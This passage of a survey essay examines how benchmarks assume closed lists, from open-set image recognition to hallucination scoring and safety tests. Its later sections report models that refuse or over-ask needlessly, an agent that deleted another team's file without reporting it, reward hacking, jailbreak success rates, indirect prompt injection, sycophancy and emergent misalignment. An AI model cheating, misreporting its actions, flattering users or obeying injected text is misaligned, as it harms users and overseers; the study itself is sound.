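| MNIST digits | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR, 10 unknown classes | 81.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | 80.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 79.3 | 83.0 |

The simple method beat the best specialized one on four of the six tests. When Vaze and colleagues gave a leading specialized method the same improved training, its average was within 0.03 points of the simple method's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better training rather than from the specialized methods. Earlier papers often left out the accuracy on known classes, so readers couldn't tell which was responsible.

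### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also thought that the standard tests didn't clearly define a new class. In one test, a network learns four kinds of vehicle and then has to reject pictures of bees and babies. It might reject them because of differences in color or texture, without having learned anything about what makes a vehicle.

Their own Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of the bird, aircraft and car tests in the previous section, reduces this problem because each of those tests covers only one kind of thing. People had labeled every bird picture for 312 visual attributes, including bill shape and breast color. Vaze and colleagues used these labels to calculate how similar each unknown species was to the known ones and sorted the unknown species by difficulty. They treated cars and aircraft similarly. For ImageNet, they measured the distance between classes in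 its category tree and chose 1,000 distant classes and 1,000 close ones from the full collection. The table shows the results for the simple raw-score method, in percent.

| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 100 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Cars | 98 | 98 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 82.2 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 50 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 82.3 |
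| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

On birds, cars and aircraft, this simple method scored higher in 2022 than the 2026 combination of SpHOR and SmoothOperator described in the previous section. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the newer method isn't necessarily worse, but the result suggests that training details can matter more than the choice of method.

The table also shows that accuracy is a limited guide to open-set performance. The car classifier got 97.1% of known cars right and the aircraft classifier 91.7% of known aircraft, yet they did about equally well on hard unknowns. A buyer may be able to use accuracy to pick which of two classifiers is better at rejecting unknown cars, but not to judge whether the better one is good enough. In face search, the best systems missed 0.1% of people without a threshold and at least 3% with one, and nobody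 could have predicted the higher figure from the lower.

At most, this finding has given researchers a reason since 2022 not to add a separate open-set test. It can't explain why benchmarks were closed in the first place, because until then researchers mostly treated classifying known classes and noticing new ones as separate abilities, and there was some reason to expect that a classifier closely fitted to its known classes would be worse at noticing new ones.

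### The "wrong question" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raised a more fundamental objection to these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argued that neither methods based on a classifier's scores nor those based on its internal features measure whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. The first kind measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and the second measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data.

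In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether a common feature-based method could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The method's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network's training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

Larger networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, score-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model was 96.3% accurate on its closed-set task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task, matching questions with answers.

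To see how much better any method could do, Li and colleagues trained a detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, though a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from the largest network, which had been trained on a huge collection of web images, this detector fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on unknown objects similar to ImageNet's. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their detector was limited to flat boundaries and a more flexible one might have separated more of the pictures. But real methods did considerably worse than this detector, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limit.

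Li and colleagues' critique is compatible with what Vaze and colleagues found. Both groups found that better networks reject unknown inputs better and that simple thresholds do about as well as complicated methods. They disagree mainly about how far this improvement can go. The evidence for pessimism is strongest when there are few known classes, because a network trained to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object learns many more features. Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes, although they found that the gains on similar unknowns come very slowly.

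The critique is a weak explanation for the lack of open-set tests, for the same reason the impossibility theorems are. If the methods don't work, a benchmark with unknown classes would show it.

### Separate communities

Work on unknown inputs is also split among several communities. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection use many of the same datasets, but Vaze and colleagues point out that researchers in out-of-distribution detection may train on extra images as examples of unfamiliar inputs, while those in open-set recognition normally may not. Readers therefore can't compare the results directly. Novelty detection, anomaly detection and the discovery of new categories have their own tests.

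This split probably made it harder for any one test to become standard. But face recognition is divided too, and NIST runs separate standard tests for checking whether two photographs show the same person, searching a gallery, searching video and telling twins apart, among others. Image recognition had no organization in that role, so its split looks more like a result of having no common test than the cause.

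### Where the unknowns come from

One objection to open-set tests is that whoever builds one has to choose the unknown classes, which amounts to drawing up a second closed list. The choice of classes affects the results far more than their number does. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes close to the known ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6.

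Good results on one set of unfamiliar pictures may also fail to carry over to another. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last group. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that group but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. They also found that the features that best separate ImageNet's objects from one set of unfamiliar pictures can make a detector worse on another set.

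Unknowns are easier to choose in the fields that have open-set tests. For a face search, they are people who are not on file, and NIST can leave as many people out of the gallery as it likes. For website fingerprinting, they are the other pages people visit, which researchers can take from rankings of popular sites or from browsing logs. FungiTastic selects them by date. In each case the test makers can draw the unknowns from a definite population instead of inventing them, but no such population exists for "any object that is not on ImageNet's list".

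A test of object recognition would always be open to dispute, but that doesn't explain why there was no standard test at all. Bendale and Boult, and later Vaze and colleagues, took unknown classes from the part of ImageNet outside the usual 1,000 categories. The organizers of the ImageNet competition could have done the same from the start, and their selection would have been hardly more arbitrary than their choice of 118 dog breeds.

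### Who has to deal with the false alarms

Leaderboards gave researchers little reason to report two error rates, but the face-search tests show that two rates can produce a simple ranking. The organizers fix the false alarm rate and rank the systems by their miss rate. This only requires someone to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, which a border agency can work out from the number of travelers and the number of officers available to check the alarms. ImageNet competitors had no such limit to work from, because no one had to deal with their false alarms.

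This fits the other fields fairly well. Network operators wouldn't use intrusion detectors that wasted their analysts' time. In website fingerprinting, Tor's developers objected to the closed-world results because those results made their software look broken. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that open-set testing stayed marginal where no one had to deal with false alarms and leaderboards didn't count them. The most likely reason the reject option disappeared from MNIST is similar.

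FungiTastic fits this pattern less well, because it seems to include unknown species without having been forced to. An easy supply of unknowns can apparently be enough to produce an open-set test. But that test is only one of several tasks in FungiTastic, whereas results at a fixed false alarm rate are central to face search.

The risk of serious mistakes is also not enough on its own to make a field adopt open-set testing. A missed tumor is at least as serious as a false match at a border, yet the tumor data in *WILDS* have only two classes and no unknown diseases. One difference is that organizations that use face recognition were involved in testing it. Grother and colleagues thank the US Department of Homeland Security and its border agency for supporting their work, whereas *WILDS* was built mainly by machine learning researchers, who would not be treating the patients themselves.

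## How the closed world persists in tests of language models

An image classifier always picks a class from a fixed list. A language model writes free text, so it can reply that a question has no answer or that it doesn't know. But most tests of language models have restored the fixed list, the forced choice, or both, through their questions or their scoring.

### Questions that always have an answer

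In 2016, researchers at Stanford released SQuAD, an influential early test of reading. A program received a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and had to pick out the words in the paragraph that answered the question. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a program could do well by choosing the most likely phrase without checking whether it answered the question.

In 2018 Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that could not be answered from the paragraphs provided. They paid people to write questions that looked answerable. One paragraph, for example, mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, as well as the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. If the question is what the treaty was called, the Act is a tempting wrong answer. A strong system that had scored 86% on the old test scored 66% on the new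 one, where a system that declined every question would have scored about 49%.

Developers closed the gap quickly once a leaderboard counted unanswerable questions, and in 2019 the best entries passed the human score of 89.5%. But like Reiter's databases, SQuAD 2.0 treats its own record as complete. A question counts as unanswerable if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer, so a program that had learned the treaty's name elsewhere still had to decline. A high score therefore shows that a program can check a paragraph for an answer, but not that it can recognize gaps in what it has learned.

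CLINC150, which Stefan Larson and colleagues released in 2019, does the same for digital assistants. The program must work out which of 150 things a user wants, such as checking a bank balance or booking a flight. The main test contains 4,500 requests that fit the list and 1,000 that don't. The best classifier correctly identified about 97% of the requests that fit but flagged only about 40% of those that didn't, even though its training data included 100 examples of requests outside the list. Its overall accuracy was about 87%. When Larson and colleagues instead had it reject any request where its confidence fell below a threshold, it still flagged only about half of the requests outside the list.

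### Multiple choice

Many well-known tests of language models are multiple choice, partly because a program can grade a letter instantly. Each question comes with its own short list of classes, and exactly one option is right. A model can find the right one by ruling out the others or by picking the least bad option.

To test how much models depend on the right answer being listed, researchers have replaced it with "none of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), this lowered accuracy from about 63.2% to 28.5%. *None of the Others* (2025) made a similar change to four sets of questions in English and Spanish. Models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models on the original questions but fell well below its peers on the altered ones.

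These drops probably exaggerate how badly the models detect a missing answer. "None of the above" is seldom right in published tests, so a model may have learned to avoid the phrase. The instruction to choose an option can also suggest that the least bad one is acceptable. That reading makes sense in business ethics, where several options may be defensible, but not in mathematics, where the model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* found a much smaller drop in mathematics than in business ethics. Most of the models in these studies are also long outdated.

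If "none of the above" replaces the right option every time, a program that always picks it would score 100%. *WiCkeD* (2025), by Ahmed Elhady, Eneko Agirre and Mikel Artetxe, avoided this by replacing an option chosen at random, so that with four options "none of the above" is right about a quarter of the time. The average accuracy of 18 models across six tests fell by 12.1 percentage points. This drop is a fairer estimate of how much the ordinary format helps.

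*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pooled the options for several questions, so that a model had to match each question with its answer. With three questions of ten options each, guessing gets all three right once in 1,000 tries in the ordinary format, but only about once in 24,000 with pooling. Every model lost accuracy on every test. On QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, the best model got 79% of the question groups entirely right in the ordinary format and 68% with pooling. In one experiment with groups of three to six questions, five models ranked in the same order at every group size, which fits the earlier finding that changing a test affects rankings less than scores. Pooling still guarantees that every question has an answer among the options, but it makes the answer harder to find by elimination.

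*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the options altogether. It tested twelve models on four medical benchmarks, including large and small models from the same companies. The large models led the small ones by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without them, and the gap grew for all six companies. Multiple-choice scores could therefore mislead a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers, since in practice the model won't be given a short list of diagnoses that is guaranteed to include the right one.

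### When the user supplies the class list

Vision-language models seem to remove the need for a fixed list of labels in image recognition. A model such as CLIP turns a picture and any number of short texts into lists of numbers, then finds the text whose numbers best match the picture's. The user can type "fox" or "rusty bicycle" without retraining the model, so researchers call these models open-vocabulary.

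Dimity Miller and colleagues pointed out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that the texts a user types act as a class list. If the user types only "dog" and "cat", the model matches a fox with one of them, just as a classifier trained on two classes would. In their tests, models often gave unlisted objects one of the listed names. Settings that detected most of the listed objects also produced many false detections, and stricter settings missed many listed objects.

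Miller and colleagues found that lengthening the list of texts made the problem worse. Each added text is another wrong name that the model can assign to a listed object, and no list covers everything. They also tried adding meaningless texts to match objects that fit none of the real ones, much like the old background class.

Miller and colleagues also had to redefine an unknown class, because CLIP's huge training set probably included most kinds of object. They counted an object as unknown if it was missing from the user's list, whether or not it had appeared in the training set. For example, CLIP may label a fox as a dog because "fox" is not on the list, even though its training set probably included foxes.

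### Test questions in the training data

*None of the Others* attributes much of the drop in accuracy it reports to memorization. If a question and its answer were in the training data, a model can pick the familiar option without reasoning. Replacing that option removes the shortcut. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where many popular tests are also available, so some test questions are in the training data. The training and test data then overlap, as well as coming from the same pool.

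Such overlap, usually called contamination, undermines the guarantee described earlier for a held-back test set, because that guarantee holds only if nobody used the test data to build the system. Contamination is also hard to measure, because most developers don't publish their training data. *From Small to Large* tested for it by showing models only a question's four options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the questions, and models that reconstructed more also tended to be more accurate.

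That result is worrying, but the 25% doesn't measure memorization alone. A model with good medical knowledge can infer a lot about a question from its four options. If they are all drugs for the same disease, for example, the question is probably about treating it. More capable models would then do better at both tasks even if they had never seen the questions.

Writing new questions gives a more direct estimate. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote a set of school arithmetic problems to match a popular older one. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models scored only slightly lower. A small drop does not show whether a model can handle different kinds of problem, because the new problems, like the new test sets for ImageNet, were designed to resemble the old ones.

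### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even new questions that require free-text answers usually have scoring rules that favor guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring is one reason models produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

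Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The intuition is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor imitation of the text.

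Developers could correct this in later training, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Like the accuracy scores of image benchmarks, these tests usually give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

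They propose to state a confidence target $p$ in the instructions and to subtract $p/(1-p)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $p$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. It is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

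| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Telling models the confidence target affects how they rank. If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses readily wins when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often wins when it is high. The two census systems with crossing curves would similarly have suited different buyers. If the instructions give the target, a model can adjust, and a single model may be best at every target. Kalai and colleagues also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

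OpenAI illustrated the point in an article accompanying the paper, using two of its own models and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy by two percentage points, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives it a score of −51 per 100 questions, compared with −4 for the newer model.

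The mathematics shows that guessing raises the score, but not that test scores are the main reason models guess. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to research in which raters often preferred confident answers to hedged ones. If these ratings are a large part of why models guess, changing the benchmarks will help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

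### Tests that give credit for declining

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in 2025 to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Many of the questions in its 20 datasets have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something still unknown. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at this on average, even on mathematics problems, which such training targets. This training commonly rewards correct final answers, so the result fits the argument about grading. Careful instructions made the models decline more often.

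A model can also signal doubt by hedging, but hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a user who trusted only the unhedged answers would still often have been misled. Some questions left out what they referred to, and the models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered such a question instead, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7% of the time.

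The most prominent test that scores declining to answer is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. According to the launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), all but three of the models tested at that time were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

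The test reports accuracy, a net score and a "hallucination rate", a term that is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version introduced in October 2026, defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in late 2026, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and the remaining 9% were partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate was therefore 12/21, or about 57%, although only about one in eight of its responses was false.

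Leading models differ widely in their hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest, about 4%. On accuracy alone, which treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The hallucination rate can also change quickly between generations. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose slightly. These two figures come from an older version of the test, so they aren't comparable with the later ones.

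Artificial Analysis also checked the test for contamination by comparing results on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If models had memorized the published answers, the public score should have been higher.

The company also counts declining to answer in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In June the weights were 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So at least one influential leaderboard now does part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

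However, its formula can make a model look worse for answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines to answer 9. If it instead answered one of those 9 correctly, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of its failures. Under the index's weights, the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so its total would fall slightly. The net score avoids this problem by subtracting one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

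Most of the other tests in the index still give no credit for declining. In the company's separate test of legal work, a model can use a special command to abandon a task as impossible. It then scores zero, as it would for a serious hallucination, so it loses nothing by attempting the task anyway.

### Needless refusals

The main objection to rewarding "I don't know" is that people want answers. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would probably abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions. He had no data on how users actually react, but the concern is reasonable. A guess can be very useful to someone who can check it, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway. (Refusing harmful requests is a separate matter.)

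Measures of hallucination alone also reward models for saying very little. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in late 2026, at 8%. It rarely gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows.

Confidence targets address part of the objection, because testers can set the target at zero where guesses are welcome. But when a model declines to answer a factual question, the tester usually can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, so needless refusals are hard to detect.

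ClosureBench, the test by Belardinelli and colleagues described in the first section, reveals needless refusals because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The versions of a scenario differ only in the statement about which records are complete, so the tester knows when "unknown" is right. In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the answer is the same under all three readings. A program that always treats a missing fact as unknown would therefore get 70% of the prompts right, but it would never get all three versions right in a scenario where the reading changes the answer.

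In a variant of the test, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. It should deny a request for any service missing from a complete list of approvals. The DeepSeek and Mistral models instead asked for more information in 21% to 39% of such cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, so the task is possible. Such questions would annoy a business, because the answer was already in the record.

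In another variant, the set of complete records changes during the conversation. At one point every record is complete, so a missing fact counts as false. Later, only some records remain complete. If the relevant record is still complete, the answer should stay "false", but Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time and Mistral Small 79%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 4% of the time.

These results come from templated prompts that state which records are complete. Real records rarely include this information, so they are probably harder to interpret. The errors go in both directions. When given a single record that was complete for the relevant kind of fact, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered "unknown" in about half of the cases where the answer should have been "false". When the facts came from one complete and one incomplete source, it made the opposite mistake in about 30% of the relevant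 cases, treating a fact missing from the incomplete source as false. Training it to answer "unknown" less often might reduce the first error but would probably make the second more common.

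## The fixed list of harms in safety testing

Most safety tests check whether a model declines when a user asks for help with a crime, which is usually the right response. No program can score the question "is this model safe?", so test designers first replace it with a list of harms. They write prompts for each harm, have a grader judge the responses, and combine the judgments into a score. The list has the same role as the class list of an image benchmark, and a harm missing from the list can't lower the score.

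### How AILuminate produces a grade

AILuminate, from the nonprofit MLCommons, is one of the best documented of these tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. An open working group agreed on 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, matter only in some products.

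The official test has 1,000 secret prompts for each hazard, and developers can practice on another set of the same size. Three contractors wrote the prompts, imitating two kinds of user. One asks for harmful help outright, and the other knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

A group of language models then checks whether each response breaks the written rules. Under these rules, a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot itself may not. Medical or legal advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. MLCommons tuned the language models to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many harmless responses. The resulting margin of error can span more than one grade.

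Ghosh and colleagues write that a grader for a benchmark is easy to train because the full set of prompts is "bounded and known". MLCommons warns on its results page that the prompts are a selection from "an infinite space of possible prompts". Both statements are correct, since the test uses a fixed set of prompts and users might type anything.

The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules:

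$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

MLCommons divides a system's violation rate by a reference rate, which is the higher of the rates for the two safest small models with openly available weights. A system with more than three times the reference rate is rated "Poor", and one with less than half of it is rated "Very Good". "Fair" and "Good" lie in between. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 responses in 12,000.

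Suppose the reference system breaks the rules on 2% of the prompts for every hazard. A new system is perfect on 11 hazards but gives dangerous help on a tenth of the weapons prompts:

| | Prompts | Violations, reference | Violations, new system | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 5.0 | Poor |
| Other 11 hazards | 11,000 | 220 | 0 | 0 | Excellent |
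| All | 12,000 | 240 | 100 | 0.42 | Very Good |

A buyer can see the problem in the separate hazard grades but not in the overall grade. Each listed hazard counts for one twelfth of the overall grade. Unlisted hazards don't count toward it and get no separate grade.

AILuminate has grown since then, but it still covers the same hazards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives totals of 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 tested models, still in 12 hazard categories. The family now includes a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to MLCommons, this test uses the same hazards and grading rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreaks. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe,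 a company that automatically reworked its prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Varying the prompts in these ways gives new information about known hazards but, as with image classes, none about unknown ones.

### Two trackers from December 2026

A program that refused every request would get the top grade on AILuminate. The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, avoids this by including harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index pools five evaluations, four of them already public. The index's score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

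The index's five risk areas are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Artificial Analysis drew up the list with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organizations. The first version of the index scores only parts of cybersecurity and content. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out harms where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation, and those that depend heavily on context, such as privacy. That is a sensible way to start, but it means harms are chosen partly by how easily people can agree on a score. A model that gave out people's home addresses would lose points on AILuminate but not on the index.

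The security company Gray Swan launched a rival, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the same day. It has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control). The other five match Artificial Analysis's list almost word for word. Gray Swan was one of that list's supporters, so the agreement is weak evidence that either list is complete.

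The tracker's most striking results are for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which covers agents, or models that carry out tasks with software tools. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

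| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. The order also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A pooled score for the two hazards would depend on the weight given to each, and choosing weights is harder with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan publishes the results separately.

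### How much the tests overlap

Combining tests could cover more harms. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing benchmarks, which covered six kinds of risk, and ran them on 24 models. It cites a review by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024.

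Many of these tests also measure much the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a model passes an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's level on some hidden trait, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, a model at level 1 passes 88% of the time and a model at level 0 passes 50% of the time. If the item is much easier, with $b = -3$, both pass more than 99% of the time, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

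Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three traits explained most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score. A longer list of named harms may therefore add less information than it seems to, because a model that refuses one kind of crime tends to refuse the others. The analysis can detect this duplication, but it can't show which harms all eight benchmarks leave out, because it uses only items that people have already written.

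### The risk areas that companies track

Developers have their own lists of harms. A company names a few severe risks, sets thresholds for the abilities that would create them, and tests each new model for those abilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before developing it further.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It also committed OpenAI to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk not on the list. The April 2025 revision tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It placed several other risks, including nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, in a second group for further research, and left persuasion out of both groups.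 Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI's revision also set conditions for tracking a risk. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is reasonable for a list that triggers safeguards, since a threshold has no effect if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the requirement keeps a risk off the list until someone builds a test for it, and researchers have less reason to build one while no company tracks the risk. OpenAI's research group partly addresses this problem.

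### Harms that the tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The model praised bad plans and encouraged users' doubts and anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but its evaluation scores were good and a trial with users had gone well. Researchers had studied this behavior, which they call sycophancy, for years, but OpenAI said afterwards that none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked it. By late 2026, the Frontier Hazard Tracker included a benchmark for sycophancy.

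In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant is asked for code and writes it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing else harmful. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming and used a second model to score how well the answers fitted human values.

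On eight questions the researchers selected, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested to a bored user that taking a large dose of sleeping pills might be interesting. On a broader set of questions the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the code alone can't explain the change.

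The trained model still refused most harmful requests. It complied with a standard set of them about 4% of the time, compared with about 65% for a model that the researchers had trained to comply. A test made up only of such requests would have missed most of the change. The advice about sleeping pills falls under self-harm, which is on AILuminate's list, but AILuminate's prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, and a person who says they are bored is neither. A test can therefore miss a hazard that is on its list if its prompts cover only the situations where the designers expect that hazard.

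Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe behavior they have learned in training. Faisal cites later research, published by Anthropic in August 2026, that connected the effect to more ordinary training. Models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. That makes Gray Swan's cheating rates more worrying, because they may indicate problems that the 25 scenarios don't test for.

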